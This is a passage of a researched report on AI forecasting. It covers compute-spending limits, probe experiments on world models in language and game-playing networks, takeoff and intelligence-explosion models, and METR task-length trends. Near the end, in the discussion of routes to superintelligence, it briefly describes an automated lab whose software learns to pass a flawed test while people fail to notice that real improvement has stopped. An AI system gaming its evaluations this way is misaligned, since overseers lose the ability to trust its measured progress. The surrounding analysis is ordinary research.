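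Crox also put Epoch's figures into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and got a forecast of AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current expectations. The match gives the model some support but doesn't confirm it, because people who expect AGI around 2030 have often based that view on the same trends.

### Why growth in computation should slow around 2030

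The faster a company increases its spending, the sooner it reaches the limit of what it can spend. If the computation used for training grows 3.6 times a year and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only about 1.3 a year. The remaining factor of 2.7 has to come from larger budgets and longer training runs. Runs can't get much longer, because a company that trains one model for several years will be overtaken by a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms.

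Suppose the largest run cost $1 billion in 2025 and all of the 2.7-fold annual growth comes from spending. The largest run would then cost about $140 billion in 2030 and pass $300 billion, roughly 1% of American GDP, late that year. Starting from $300 million would delay this by little more than a year. Cotra assumed slower growth in spending, which would reach the same limit in the early 2040s.

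After that, if spending grew only with the economy, at 3% a year, and hardware kept improving as fast as before, training computation would grow about 1.36 times a year. A tenfold increase would take seven and a half years, compared with less than two today. Limits on electricity and chip production could slow growth earlier. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also forecasts that growth in computation will start slowing in about four years, around 2029.

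The limit of 1% of GDP is a guess based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. If AI were already doing a large share of paid work, investors might be willing to spend several times as much, but with growth of 2.7 times a year, even a tenfold higher limit would be reached only about two years later. Better algorithms could make up for some of the slowdown, but researchers need computing power to test them, so algorithmic progress might slow too.

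If computation drives progress, the chance of a breakthrough in any one year should be highest while computation is growing fastest, and then fall. Cotra's 2022 forecast follows this pattern, with a chance of almost 4% a year in the late 2030s and only 1% a year in the 2040s. Spending has since risen faster than she assumed, so by the same reasoning the peak would now come around 2030. This implies that transformative AI is likely to arrive fairly soon, but that the wait could be long if it doesn't.

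## 2022 to 2025: tests of whether language models contain a world model

Forecasts based on computing power assume that larger networks of the same kind will keep gaining abilities. LeCun denies this for language models, partly because he thinks a system that learns only from text can't recover what the text leaves out. From 2022, researchers tested a version of this claim on networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. They started with board games, street maps and orbits, because the "world" behind such sequences is simple enough to check exactly.

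### How a probe works

A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers. For a network that predicts moves in a board game, the method has four steps:

1. Run the network on many games and save its activations after each move.
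2. Train the probe to predict from the activations whether a given square is empty, black or white.
3. Test the probe on new games, and compare it with a probe trained on a network with random weights.
4. Change the activations until the probe reports a different board, and check whether the network's predicted moves fit the new board.

The comparison in step 3 is needed because even an untrained network passes on some information about its input. Step 4 tests whether the network uses the information, because information can be recovered from a system that doesn't use it, just as an engineer could work out the temperature from how far a bridge has expanded.

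A *linear* probe only takes weighted sums of the activations. A *non-linear* probe is a small network, so it can find more complicated patterns, but it is also more likely to compute the information itself rather than find it already represented in the activations.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied this method to Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. Their network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and received each game as a list of moves, such as "C5", without the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on roughly 112,000 games between strong human players.

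The version trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because Li and colleagues also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The retrained network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games.

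The probes gave these error rates per square, taking the best layer in each case:

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT if the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of by colour. With these labels, the probe's error fell to 0.4%. The earlier results had suggested that the model represented the board in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so it tracks which discs belong to the player about to move. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe also has to combine this with whose turn it is,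 which a weighted sum can't do.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and changed the activations so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and wrong moves as errors. The network made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect on its predictions. On boards that no legal game can reach, it made 0.06. The result on these boards is the best evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, because they can't have been in its training data. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors on ordinary positions with a simpler method, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations.

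But the network doesn't always compute the whole board before the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network probably uses several methods at once.

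Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board without labelled examples, reporting accuracies of up to 99%, and found similar features in all seven models. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one small network. But they trained the models on Othello first, so the experiment doesn't show what a language model learns from ordinary text.

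### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested models that had learned from ordinary text. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same for the dates of historical figures' deaths, of artworks and of news headlines. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes explained this much of the variation in names they had not seen:

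| Names | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 91% |
| Places in the United States | 86% |
| Places in New York City | 36% |
| Historical figures | 84% |
| Songs, films and books | 89% |
| News headlines | 75% |

Smaller models did worse on every set. The probes might also have worked without a map if the model stored only which country each place was in. A probe could then learn where the countries are and put every place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. The error rose from 7% to 16%, on a scale where random guessing scores 50%. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, and they can't rule out that the model stores finer regional labels instead.

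They also found single neurons whose activation varies with place or date. When they held the activation of one such neuron at a set value in the smallest Llama-2 model, the model changed the decade it gave for a famous song, film and book, so it does use this information. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, makes a similar claim about space.

These results don't settle the dispute with LeCun. His claim concerned what text leaves out, and books and websites contain plenty of information about where cities are. A map of places is also static. As Gurnee and Tegmark say, it is at most an ingredient of a model that predicts how the world changes.

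### A taxi model with an impossible map

Predicting a legal next step is a weak test of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full, yet it has no information about the board. They proposed two stricter tests:

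- *Compression*: if two sequences lead to the same situation, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction*: if two sequences lead to different situations, the model should allow the continuations that are possible in one and not in the other.

They tried these on networks trained to give directions in Manhattan. They used records of where taxi rides began and ended to generate turn-by-turn directions on a map of 4,580 intersections, then trained the networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and a third from random wandering. The last column shows how often each network still reached the destination by a valid route when each turn it chose had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn.

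| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | Under 10% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | Almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | Under 10% |
| Random wandering | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Without detours, the first network had a 99% success rate, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, its success rate fell to about two-thirds. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and roughly 68% of trips that long would have no detour, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

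Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's directions, using an algorithm that added false streets only when real ones could not account for the directions. Even the map from the wandering network, which handled detours best, had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added errors to correct directions at the network's own error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. A network can therefore handle many detours despite having a badly wrong map, though the wandering network began to fail when three-quarters of its turns were replaced.

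In the retest of Othello-GPT, the version trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, while the version trained on championship games did badly on both and failed immediately when detours were added. In both Othello and Manhattan, the network trained on more varied sequences had the more coherent world model. Training only on good moves or shortest routes rarely requires a network to represent what happens after other moves or turns.

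They found the same weakness in large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted different further clues after each. It scored only 21% on this test, called compression, and the best of the eight models, all from 2023 and 2024, scored 53%. Later models that reason at length before answering might do better.

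### A planet model without gravity

A model can also predict very well and still learn nothing that helps with a related problem. Johannes Kepler could use the shapes of planets' orbits to predict their positions, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the forces on the planets and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on orbits would go from predicting them to learning Newton's laws.

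Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets and had it predict the rest. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. If the network had already represented masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces.

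The model's force predictions were poor. To find what law they followed, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

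One possible objection to this test is that the network had no way to learn a planet's mass from its path, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit and the simulation left out the pull between planets. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two force values from each system it was tested on, so that it only had to predict the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal something about the masses. The formula they recovered from it, *m*₁/*e*ʳ, at least made the force fall with distance but was still not Newton's law.

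The failure may also be specific to this kind of network. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and others, who recovered the law of gravitation from orbits after building Newton's laws of motion into their network. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for the failure unclear and looks for it in *inductive biases*, the kinds of pattern a network tends to learn from limited data. If building in the right bias makes the difference, that would support LeCun's view that architecture matters.

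### A theorem about general agents

Experiments can only test particular networks, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They define a world model as the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. This definition is stricter than the one in the Othello work, where probes only recovered the current board.

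The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Its rules don't change, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.2, for example, it succeeds at least 80% as often.

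In the proof, an experimenter gives the agent a series of choices between two goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The experimenter asks the agent to achieve either "the door opens at most 60 times in 100 pulls" or "the door opens more than 60 times", and the agent commits to one with its first action. A competent agent will choose the more likely goal. The experimenter then repeats the question with 61, 62 and so on. If the agent switches at about 70, its behaviour implies that the door opens about 70% of the time. By repeating this for every state and action, the experimenter can build a complete model of the environment without looking inside the agent or knowing how it was trained.

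If the true probability is *p*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

In words, the model must become more accurate as the agent gets more reliable or can handle goals with more steps. Some examples:

| True probability | Steps in the longest goals | *δ* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 101 | 0 | 7 percentage points |
| 50% | 10,001 | 0 | 0.7 points |
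| 50% | 101 | 0.75 | 14 points |
| 0.1% | 101 | 0 | 0.4 points |

An agent that often fails must therefore still have a good model if its goals are long enough. But in the last row the error can be four times the probability, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about rare events.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 paper, extends the result to agents that can't observe their whole environment.

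The theorem doesn't cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach on its next step even though its behaviour puts no limits on the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover narrow agents, such as a program that only drives one route, because they don't meet the condition about goals. It shows that an agent's behaviour contains a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

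The theorem also leaves open which design will produce general agents, because it holds for any architecture. A language model that became general enough would have learned a world model without anyone designing one. Richens and colleagues still think the result favours systems with an explicit world model, since any general agent has to learn one anyway.

### Why the results are compatible

The networks in these experiments are often like a commuter who has memorized three routes and can name the street at every point along them, but gets lost when one is closed. A probe can find the current intersection or board because that information helps the network predict the next step. To pass the tests by Vafa and colleagues, the network must also treat the same situation in the same way regardless of how it arose, and use this knowledge in a new task.

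Their 2025 work gives a direct example from Othello. They took networks that already predicted moves and trained them to predict the whole board as well. The predicted boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the true board. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict moves. Even Nanda and colleagues' error rate of 0.4% per square would put at least one mistake on nearly a quarter of full boards, if errors on different squares were independent.

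The theorem is also consistent with this evidence. It implies that an agent with a wrong model must do badly at some goals, and the detours in Manhattan are such goals. On a street map every turn has only one possible result, so *p* is 0 or 1 and the largest possible error is zero. An agent that met all the theorem's conditions would therefore need an exact map. The taxi networks fell well short of those conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to think that they had a good map.

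The Othello result is the hardest to reconcile with LeCun's argument. The network learned to represent the board without ever being shown one, so a system can recover at least some of what its training sequences leave out. The taxi and orbit results support a weaker version of his claim, that accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee a model that works in new situations. More varied training data helped in two of the experiments, which suggests that some of the failures came from the data rather than the method.

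Most of the detailed evidence comes from small networks. Othello-GPT had roughly 25 million parameters, the orbit network 109 million and the taxi networks at most 1.5 billion. There is less evidence from large models trained on ordinary text, mainly the Llama-2 maps and the seating puzzles, and those models are far behind the leading ones of 2026. Larger models had better maps in Gurnee and Tegmark's tests, but size didn't reliably help with the puzzles, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 did better on compression than the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Outsiders can't probe the leading closed models because the companies don't release their activations, but they can still test the models' behaviour, as the compression test and the theorem's method do.

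## 2023 to 2026: models of the step from automated AI research to superintelligence

Forecasters usually date artificial superintelligence (ASI) by estimating when AI will be able to do AI research, then adding the time they expect superintelligence to take after that. If automated research arrives in 2030 and the *takeoff*, the period from then to superintelligence, lasts two years, ASI arrives in 2032. Forecasters rarely try to settle whether a language model has a coherent internal map.

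The split follows from Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Until AI can do the research, progress depends on people and chips, and forecasters can extend the trends in both. After that, the AI systems doing the research multiply and improve. The old trends are then a poor guide, and forecasters have no earlier case to which they can fit a new model.

### Davidson's takeoff model

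Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extended Cotra's biological anchors to cover AI that speeds up its own development. Davidson estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably switch to AI within a year if they made it a priority. Takeoff in this sense therefore starts earlier than under the usual definition and ends at roughly AGI.

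He began with the distance. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then worked out how fast companies would cover that distance:

| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with no help from AI | 8 |
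| More careful treatment of human investment, still with no help from AI | 12 |
| AI also speeds up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 |

In the model, AI's own contribution shortens the takeoff from 12 years to five. The takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth. Davidson's personal range was wider, from about four months to 20 years.

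In the simulations, takeoff is shorter when AGI is easier to build, because less progress remains to be made and companies can still increase the share of the world's chips they put into one training run. Early AGI dates and fast takeoffs therefore tend to occur together, and adding a median takeoff length to a median AGI date hides this correlation.

Davidson guessed that the last step, from AGI to superintelligence, would take less than a year. He expected AGI to multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. Forecast dates for superintelligence depend heavily on this step, but he said it had not been his main focus. His model also leaves out training data and the delays in deploying new systems.

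### The feedback equation

Whether a tenfold effort keeps paying off depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Forecasters borrow an equation for this from the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a company can run on a fixed set of chips, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β),

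where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research divides among many workers. If λ is 0.7, doubling the researchers speeds up progress only 1.6 times, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvement becomes as the software gets better. The feedback appears in three steps:

1. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β).
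2. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as good runs twice as many researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*.
3. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β).

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, and progress slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually state this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, with a threshold of 1. While people still do the research, *r* is also roughly the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, which gives a way to estimate it.

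Every doubling of *A* multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β−λ). Here are three cases with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes six months:

| Doubling | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Third | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Tenth | 28.5 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
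| All ten together | 148 | 60 | 35 |

In the last column, even an endless series of doublings would finish within 46 months. Software can't improve without limit, so the equation must fail before then. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that the effective limit of software is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the point of full automation, or about 20 to 53 doublings. If *r* is 1.25, the first 20 doublings would take 43 months and the next 33 would take less than three months.

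The threshold matters less than it may seem, because automation also brings a one-off jump in research effort. Suppose software doubles once a year until AI makes research ten times faster. The next doubling then takes 1.2 months. Even if *r* is only 0.8 and progress slows from there, software doubles six times in the first year, which would have taken six years at the earlier pace. But we can't tell from the equation whether six doublings are enough for superintelligence, because *A* is the number of researchers and doesn't measure what they can do.

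### Estimates of *r*

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has the most direct estimates. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every test of a proposed change and the playing strength it adds. Epoch converted the gains in strength into equivalent computing time and compared them with the number of tests. It estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so *r* could still be slightly above 1.

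The central estimates for four other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, were above 1, with computer vision at about 1.4. None of the four was statistically significantly different from 1, and each relied on a single average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing in the field. Estimates for the American economy as a whole are around 0.25 to 0.32. Returns to research do seem unusually high in software, but a chess program is narrow evidence for this.

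Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that *r* for AI is probably above 1. They started from two measurements of language models:

- The computation needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.
- The cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021.

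The first figure excludes improvements made after the main training run, and the second includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so they settled on six months for both. Software was then probably improving faster than the research workforce was growing. They also argued that efficiency understates progress because it leaves out abilities that earlier models lacked entirely.

All these estimates count only researchers, but the computing power used for experiments grew too, so they credit researchers with progress that came partly from computing power. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried to correct for this using rough figures for AI companies, in which computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, labour 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. Crediting labour with all the efficiency gains gives an *r* of about 1.3. If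 computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the return to labour alone drops to about 0.3, far below the threshold.

### Can more thinking replace more computing?

The correction matters because a software explosion, by definition, happens on a fixed stock of chips. AI would supply ever more research labour, but the capacity to run experiments would not grow with it. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing computation, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computation eventually limits progress.

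Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for the feedback equation:

| Elasticity of substitution | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* above 1, as in the basic equation |
| Exactly 1 | *r* above 1 divided by labour's share of research effort (above 3 if that share is a third) |
| Below 1 | β below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves |

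They considered the last requirement fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers would then already be enough for an explosion.

They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The more computation per employee a company adds in response, the more easily computation can replace employees. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1.

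The result reversed when they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computation. Such experiments got more expensive, because the models grew faster than the price of computation fell. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

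Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of what a company used for training. The second calculation therefore treats the number of frontier experiments a company could run as constant, even though the calculation is about that number. A later estimate suggests that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, and final training runs 10%.

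The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that good researchers need fewer and smaller experiments. An AI might test an idea at a thousandth of full scale and extrapolate. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need. That helps less if companies use those algorithms to train more ambitious models, because the experiments then have to be larger too.

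### The slowest task, the training run and the laboratory

Tasks that AI can't speed up limit the whole project in a similar way, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 70 writing code and analysing results, 20 waiting for experiments and 10 deciding what to try. If AI does the coding and analysis 100 times faster, that work takes 0.7 days and the project takes 30.7, which is 3.3 times faster overall. If AI did the same work a million times faster, the project would still take about 30 days. If AI did it 100 times faster and also cut the time for decisions to one day, the project would take 21.7 days, a speed-up of 4.6 times.

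*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models progress that both makes AI research labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In an invented example, that share starts at 10% and falls by half a percent for every 1% of progress. After the technology doubles once, the share is 7%, and Amdahl's limit on the speed-up has risen from 10 times to 14. An explosion can then continue even though the tasks depend on each other, if the share falls fast enough. The model leaves out computation for training and experiments, so it covers only one of the two bottlenecks.

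Training runs also take time. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, a company can't have more than four generations a year, however fast the equation predicts later doublings will be. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient training allows shorter runs. But a company can use each doubling of efficiency either to halve the length of a run or to train a more capable model. Some improvements, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools, need no new training run. On particular tasks, these have often helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would.

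Other knowledge must come from the physical world. Genewein and colleagues note that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for physical experiments, and that chip factories can speed up only so much. A software explosion doesn't need new chips, but superintelligence covers nearly all cognitive tasks, including some that depend on facts nobody has yet. If it takes two years to find out whether a drug helps patients live longer, a better researcher might need one trial instead of ten, but that trial would still take two years.

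### Why the feedback was not yet self-sustaining in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how close AI companies are to the threshold. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that would continue without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

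1. The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. It resembles *r* but counts computation as well as people. Both efficiency and inputs roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
2. The *research gain* is the proportional increase in research effort when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.
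3. The *capability gain* is the number of ECI points that come from multiplying effective compute by about 2.7. It is roughly 6.5.

The second number is unknown, so they calculated the minimum needed for the loop to sustain itself, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. At that level, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points of capability, which increases research effort by about 1%, which improves algorithms by another 1%.

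Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. The estimate was also for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16-point difference only roughly applies to it.

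The conclusion is sensitive to the first number. They used a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, but they also list other estimates, and repeating the calculation with those moves the threshold a good deal:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The staff's fourfold figure would already be enough under the highest estimate, which covers all kinds of software progress and not just initial training. A twofold gain, about 4% per point, would fall short in every row. These figures therefore suggest that progress is more likely than not to fall short of being self-sustaining for now, but the margin is smaller than the errors in the figures. Cunningham and colleagues add that the research gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate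 its current value, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

Crossing this threshold might bring only a *growth spurt*. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI learns to improve only one of them. If it cuts that process's computation by a factor of 100, the total falls to 50.5% of what it was. Progress looks rapid at first, then stalls once efficiency has roughly doubled, unless AI starts improving the other process.

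An acceleration could also stay narrow. Progress on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics, programming and tuning algorithms, might keep the feedback going without improving judgement or the ability to learn in unfamiliar settings. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration before a broad one. A narrow acceleration would not produce ASI by itself, though a narrow system might discover a learning method that works everywhere.

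Better algorithms may also fail to help without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that most algorithmic gains have appeared mainly in very large training runs. If this pattern is inherent to algorithms, an automated lab with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful improvements. But the pattern may instead reflect what researchers were looking for, since their companies were building larger models every year.

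### Routes that need no explosion

The feedback loop is one of four routes from AGI to ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe. Companies could also keep scaling today's methods, find a new kind of algorithm, or join many AGI systems into an organisation more capable than any of its members. The routes can run in parallel. Only scaling has a past trend to forecast from.

Genewein and colleagues define ASI by comparison with large groups of human experts, so an organisation of many AGI systems fits their definition particularly well. They estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If the first AGI were so expensive that a company could run only a few copies, the company could afford thousands a few years later, even if the AGI did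 not improve itself. A takeoff by this route would take years rather than months. However, copies of one system may all make the same mistakes, and it is an open question whether they could divide up work as well as varied human specialists.

Each route has obstacles. Scaling could run short of data, electricity or money. The organisation of AGIs would avoid some limits of single models, such as being unable to form concepts that people haven't already supplied, but it would need enormous computing power. Self-improvement faces what Genewein and colleagues call the *evaluation problem*. The feedback equation assumes that researchers can tell whether a change made the software better. A few thousand games are enough to tell with a chess program, but nobody has a quick and reliable test of general intelligence above the human level. If an automated lab relied on a flawed test, its software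 would get better at passing the test, and people might not notice that it had stopped improving at everything else.

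## From March 2025: task-length trends and the AI 2027 forecast

A takeoff model needs a starting date, usually when AI becomes able to do AI research. Since March 2025, many forecasters have estimated that date from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks:

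- 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password
- 97 tasks of one minute to 30 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity
- seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each

They then worked in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where there were no usable times, the researchers estimated the length.
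2. Each AI attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.
3. For each AI, they fitted a curve to its success rate *p* on tasks of length *t*: *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).
4. They read off the lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%. The 50% horizon is *h*, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. For an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, the curve gives:

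| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people. Among tasks at an AI's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

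### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
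| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The first five rows come from January 2026, when METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. They predate METR's March correction of a mistake in *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays an extrapolated date by five or six weeks if the horizon doubles every four months.

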